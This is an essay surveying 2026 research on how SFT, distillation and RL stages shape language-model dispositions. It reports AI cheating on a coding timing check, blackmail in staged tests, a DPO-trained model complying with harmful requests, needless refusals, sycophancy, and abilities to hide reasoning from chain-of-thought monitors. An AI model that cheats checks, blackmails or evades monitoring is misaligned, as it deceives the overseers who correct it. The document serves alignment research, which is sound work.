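Suppose imitation leaves a student with a habit in 40% of its rollouts, and the student is then retrained on its own correct rollouts for five rounds. If rollouts with the habit succeed 75% of the time and those without it succeed 40% of the time, the habit's share grows to 94%. If the habit makes no difference to correctness, its share stays at 40%, and if the two success rates are reversed, its share falls to 3%. The order of the stages also matters. If these rounds of RL came first and the student then imitated its teacher perfectly, the habit's share would end at 40%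 in all three cases.

### Gemini without its later stages

In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which also ran the response-swapping study, checked how much of a finished model's behaviour is already present after SFT. The team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only the SFT from Gemini's own training recipe. It then compared them with the production models, which had also been through later stages such as RL, on four kinds of test:

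- On alignment dilemmas, a judge model recorded how often each model made the wrong choice and how often it seemed aware of being tested.
- The refusal tests measured unsafe answers to harmful prompts and needless refusals of harmless ones that looked harmful.
- In a coding environment, the model had to optimise a solution against a timing script that it could not edit, and a judge recorded how often it cheated.
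- Judge models also looked for a list of behaviours in the reasoning and replies to 50,000 anonymised prompts from users.

The SFT-only and production models scored similarly throughout, which the team had not expected. The team now sees SFT as a good place to intervene on Gemini's behaviour, but warns against extending the finding to other model families and says it may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

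The similar rates of cheating are perhaps the most surprising result, since MacDiarmid and colleagues' models learned to cheat during RL. But those models were trained in environments that rewarded cheating. If Gemini's environments seldom did, RL was unlikely to make cheating more common.

### Could RL have changed the scores?

The experiment shows that SFT was enough to produce these behaviours in Gemini. It can't show that RL couldn't change them, because the team did not vary the RL. In the worked example, a habit that stays at 40% under one reward could go to 3% or 94% under another. Gemini's RL may also have rewarded behaviours that the SFT examples had already taught, which would have left little to change.

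The SFT examples could carry the effects of earlier RL, as R1's did. If an RL-trained Gemini wrote some of them, the SFT-only models learned indirectly from that RL, and the two stages are less distinct than they appear. The team does not say who wrote the examples.

Equal averages can also hide changes. If one model cheats on 20 of 100 tasks and the other cheats on a different 20, both have a rate of 20%, but they behave differently on 40 tasks. Errors by the judges make smaller differences harder to detect, and the team thinks many of the flags on user prompts were false alarms. If judges wrongly flagged 2% of responses and RL tripled a behaviour from 0.1% to 0.3%, the share of flagged responses would rise only from 2.1% to 2.3%.

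### Opinions on immigration

To find out what a later stage can do, a researcher has to change what it rewards. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) did this for preference training. It tracked the positions that small Llama 3 and Qwen3 models took on 550 questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" At regular points in training, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic.

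SFT changed these positions early, and the direction depended on the data. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the model reached roughly that level within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15 points. These shifts matched the datasets, as 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions. The WildChat result looks like ordinary imitation of GPT-3.5's cautious answers.

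Bhatia and colleagues then applied three kinds of preference training: DPO, SimPO and PPO, an RL algorithm that here used a learned reward model. They report little or no drift in the models' positions on two standard datasets, but on one of them, support on climate questions rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO, compared with 1 with DPO. The PPO and SimPO shifts are larger than the 15 points that SFT on Alpaca added on immigration, so the claim that SFT decides a model's positions is too strong even for this study.

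In some cases the later stage had little effect, possibly because the chosen and rejected responses in its training data usually took similar positions and differed in length, tone or style. Training on such pairs does little to favor one position over another. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues had a larger Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one for and one against, and then trained models to prefer one side.

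When the preferred responses supported immigration, the Llama model's support rose by 53 points under DPO and 15 under SimPO, but did not change under PPO. When the preferred responses opposed it, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, and PPO lowered support by just 2 points. DPO can therefore override much of what SFT taught if the preference data contain a clear contrast.

PPO's small effect depended on its KL penalty, since a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts. In theory, DPO and PPO have the same optimal solution when their rewards and penalties match, so the gap between them probably reflects the settings and how close each run came to that solution. R1-Zero's KL penalty was very loose, so PPO's small effect in this study is weak evidence of what RL does to a reasoning model.

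### A harmful habit that appeared after SFT

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of the interpretability company Goodfire describe a disposition that a later stage clearly added. They compared the SFT version of OLMo 2 7B with the version after DPO. Both refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the SFT version still refused every time, but the DPO version complied in 95% of rollouts. The same pattern appeared across 120 prompts that combined a harmful request with a formatting instruction, and it was stronger in the 32B model.

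To trace the cause, Xiao and Aranguri measured how the model's internal activity differed between the new harmful responses and the old refusals. They then measured the difference between the accepted and rejected responses in each of the 378,000 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely that difference matched the first in direction. In the highest-ranked pairs, the prompt was often an explicit or demeaning request with detailed instructions, and the accepted response complied while the rejected one refused.

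They tried three changes to the data, each time repeating DPO from the SFT version:

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair involving four of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

The last figure comes from the most effective of several sets of four models, so it may somewhat overstate the effect. These results are much stronger evidence that the habit came from the preference data than a comparison of the two versions could be. They also suggest how it arose. GPT-4o had graded responses from a pool of models, and the highest-scoring response to each prompt became the accepted one. A grader that gives credit for following instructions can easily score a crude joke in the requested format above a polite refusal.

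The OLMo 2 result is consistent with Bhatia and colleagues' findings if the effect of later training depends on how much the paired responses differ. Pairs that barely differ on immigration don't change a model's opinions, while pairs that differ sharply on crude requests can undo its refusals. Broad tests could easily miss this change because the model still refuses the same request without the formatting instruction. Similar overall refusal rates for two Gemini models would therefore not rule out such a narrow change.

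### Does a disposition survive later training?

Other experiments instil a disposition early in training and track it through later stages. Most of them try to give the model good habits, but the same question applies to bad habits inherited from a teacher.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the principles the company wants Claude to follow. Training on the best set of documents, together with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail in a staged test from 65% to 19%. To see whether such gains last, they prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One received only generic SFT, and the other three received the documents followed by different kinds of SFT. All four then went through RL in environments that targeted harmlessness.

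The advantage from the documents and the better SFT persisted through RL and seemed to add to RL's benefits. This is good evidence that a disposition can last when RL also reinforces it, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the reward depends only on correct answers.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) comes closer to that case. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini. One trained on 230,000 synthetic documents about AIs that behave well, another on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and the third on neither. Each version then went through SFT on reasoning and RL with checkable rewards in mathematics, coding and question answering, but no safety training.

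Most of the differences between the versions disappeared. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the versions still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were small. On most chat tests, the two document-trained versions behaved about equally well, and on agent tests all three had similar averages. On one chat test, the version trained on documents about badly behaved AIs scored best. Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved as RL continued.

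The experiment can't establish that outcome RL erased the dispositions. The SFT stage could have partly erased them, and OpenAI notes that there may have been too few documents to instil a lasting tendency. The documents also described AIs in the third person, whereas a teacher's traces show the student how to respond.

Imitation alone can weaken a disposition that earlier training instilled. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) studied Qwen3-32B models trained on reasoning traces and responses written by Claude Opus. The text taught a philosophy of impermanence, which made the models less prone to self-interested misconduct in staged tests. When De la Fuente and Conmy continued SFT on ordinary examples that the student model had answered itself, the model lost 88% of that improvement at the worst point. For example, if the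 Claude text had lowered misconduct from 50% to 10%, such a loss would raise it back to about 45%.

A version that had also trained on synthetic documents before the Claude text lost only 39%. Both figures come from single runs. In a related experiment, mixing in the student's own answers from the start preserved the new behaviour, but adding them afterwards eroded it.

These results may not carry over to RL. If the original Qwen3-32B wrote the later examples, the continued SFT was distillation from a teacher without the new disposition, and the student moved back towards that teacher. Outcome RL has no such teacher, because the rollouts come from the current model, which already has the disposition. De la Fuente and Conmy say that whether dispositions survive capability-focused RL is an important open question.

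*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports that a small amount of later training on conflicting data could override a motivation the model had learned earlier. This result comes from the one fairly simple setting used in most of the paper's experiments.

RL can also make a disposition harder to remove. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes OpenAI's experiments with rewarding traits such as truthfulness. The researchers fine-tuned models from before and after this training to give bad health advice. On three broader tests of alignment, the earlier model's score fell by an average of 0.36, while the RL-trained model's fell by about 0.10. On the health tests, RL reduced the drop by only 0.07.

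The researchers suggest that large amounts of RL may entrench some existing behaviour, whatever the reward. If so, RL after distillation could entrench unwanted traits inherited from the teacher as well as desirable ones, though their experiment did not test this.

### Outcome RL after distillation

The most direct test would pass a known trait from a teacher to a student through reasoning traces, then measure the trait in the student before and after outcome RL. No known study does this for a hidden trait. Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap in its work on using Claude to find alignment methods, which did not check whether the gains would last through extensive RL on other tasks.

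Some evidence comes from models that happened to go through both stages. One of them, DeepScaleR, was about as toxic as the distilled student it started from and refused needlessly about as often. But Kini and colleagues did not test R1, the student's teacher, so we can't tell whether the student inherited those rates from it.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), on a customer-support project, gives a less controlled but more direct hint. The researchers applied GRPO to an off-the-shelf model and to a version first trained with SFT on support conversations from a teacher that sometimes invented facts. The GRPO reward put most weight on accurate claims, and afterward both models invented facts less often than the teacher. The SFT-trained model still gave fewer text answers than the other one. The researchers suspect that SFT had passed on some of the teacher's preferences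 about when to answer and where to send a customer, and that GRPO only partly revised them.

The arithmetic would give that result if the reward strongly penalized invented facts and was closer to neutral on routing. But this explanation is the researchers' hypothesis, and their reward scored individual claims, so the training was not pure outcome RL.

RL can also amplify whatever tendencies a model has after SFT, especially when the reward comes from the model itself. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) examines rewards based on signals such as the model's own confidence instead of reference answers. Training changed whether the model's most likely answer was correct on only 3 of the 25 problems that the researchers followed closely. On the other 22, the model became more committed to its initial preference, right or wrong. Rewards based on reference answers would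 have penalised the wrong preferences, but not a trait that doesn't affect the answer.

The missing experiment need not be expensive, because Cloud and colleagues already have a recipe for a student that becomes misaligned by learning from correct mathematical reasoning. A researcher could train such a student with GRPO on new mathematics problems and regularly ask it the same open-ended questions during training. Giving identical RL to a student of an aligned teacher would show how much of any change was a side effect of the RL. The misaligned student's initial rate of misaligned answers should be well below 100% so that the experiment can detect amplification.

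### Distillation as the last stage

Some pipelines use distillation after RL. Solar Open 2's developers, for example, trained specialists with RL and then merged them through on-policy distillation. A habit that one specialist learned during RL could then reach the released model.

The merged model could inherit different habits for different tasks. If a conversation specialist often defers to users and a mathematics specialist rarely does, a model that imitates each in its own field might agree with a user's mistaken opinion but correct the same user's algebra. A sycophancy test that used only mathematics problems would then make the model look less sycophantic than it is.

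Less visible traits might also pass into the merged model, since Tang and colleagues and others have found subliminal transfer under on-policy distillation. Such transfer is most likely when models share a base, as specialists and the model that merges them often do. But those experiments distilled a trait directly into a student, and no known study follows a trait from an RL-trained specialist into a merged model.

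### Different stages, different parts of the problem

Some properties may not have a single deciding stage. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) studies two abilities that could make a model's reasoning less useful for monitoring. One is solving problems without a chain of thought, which reduces a model's need to write its reasoning down. The other is controlling what the chain of thought contains, which could let a model leave out revealing steps.

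The two abilities depended on different parts of training. The OpenAI researchers found that reasoning without a chain of thought improved with some changes to the network's architecture and with lower *perplexity* in the base model. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a value of 8 means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Control over the chain of thought could increase with RL and with training on model-generated data. This data includes the traces used for distillation, so imitation may also contribute to this control.

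Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring through the chain of thought to become harder as models improve. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that control over the chain of thought decreased with more post-training. Both findings could be right if the effect depends on what the later stages reward and what kind of text they use, as it did for the opinions in Bhatia and colleagues' models.
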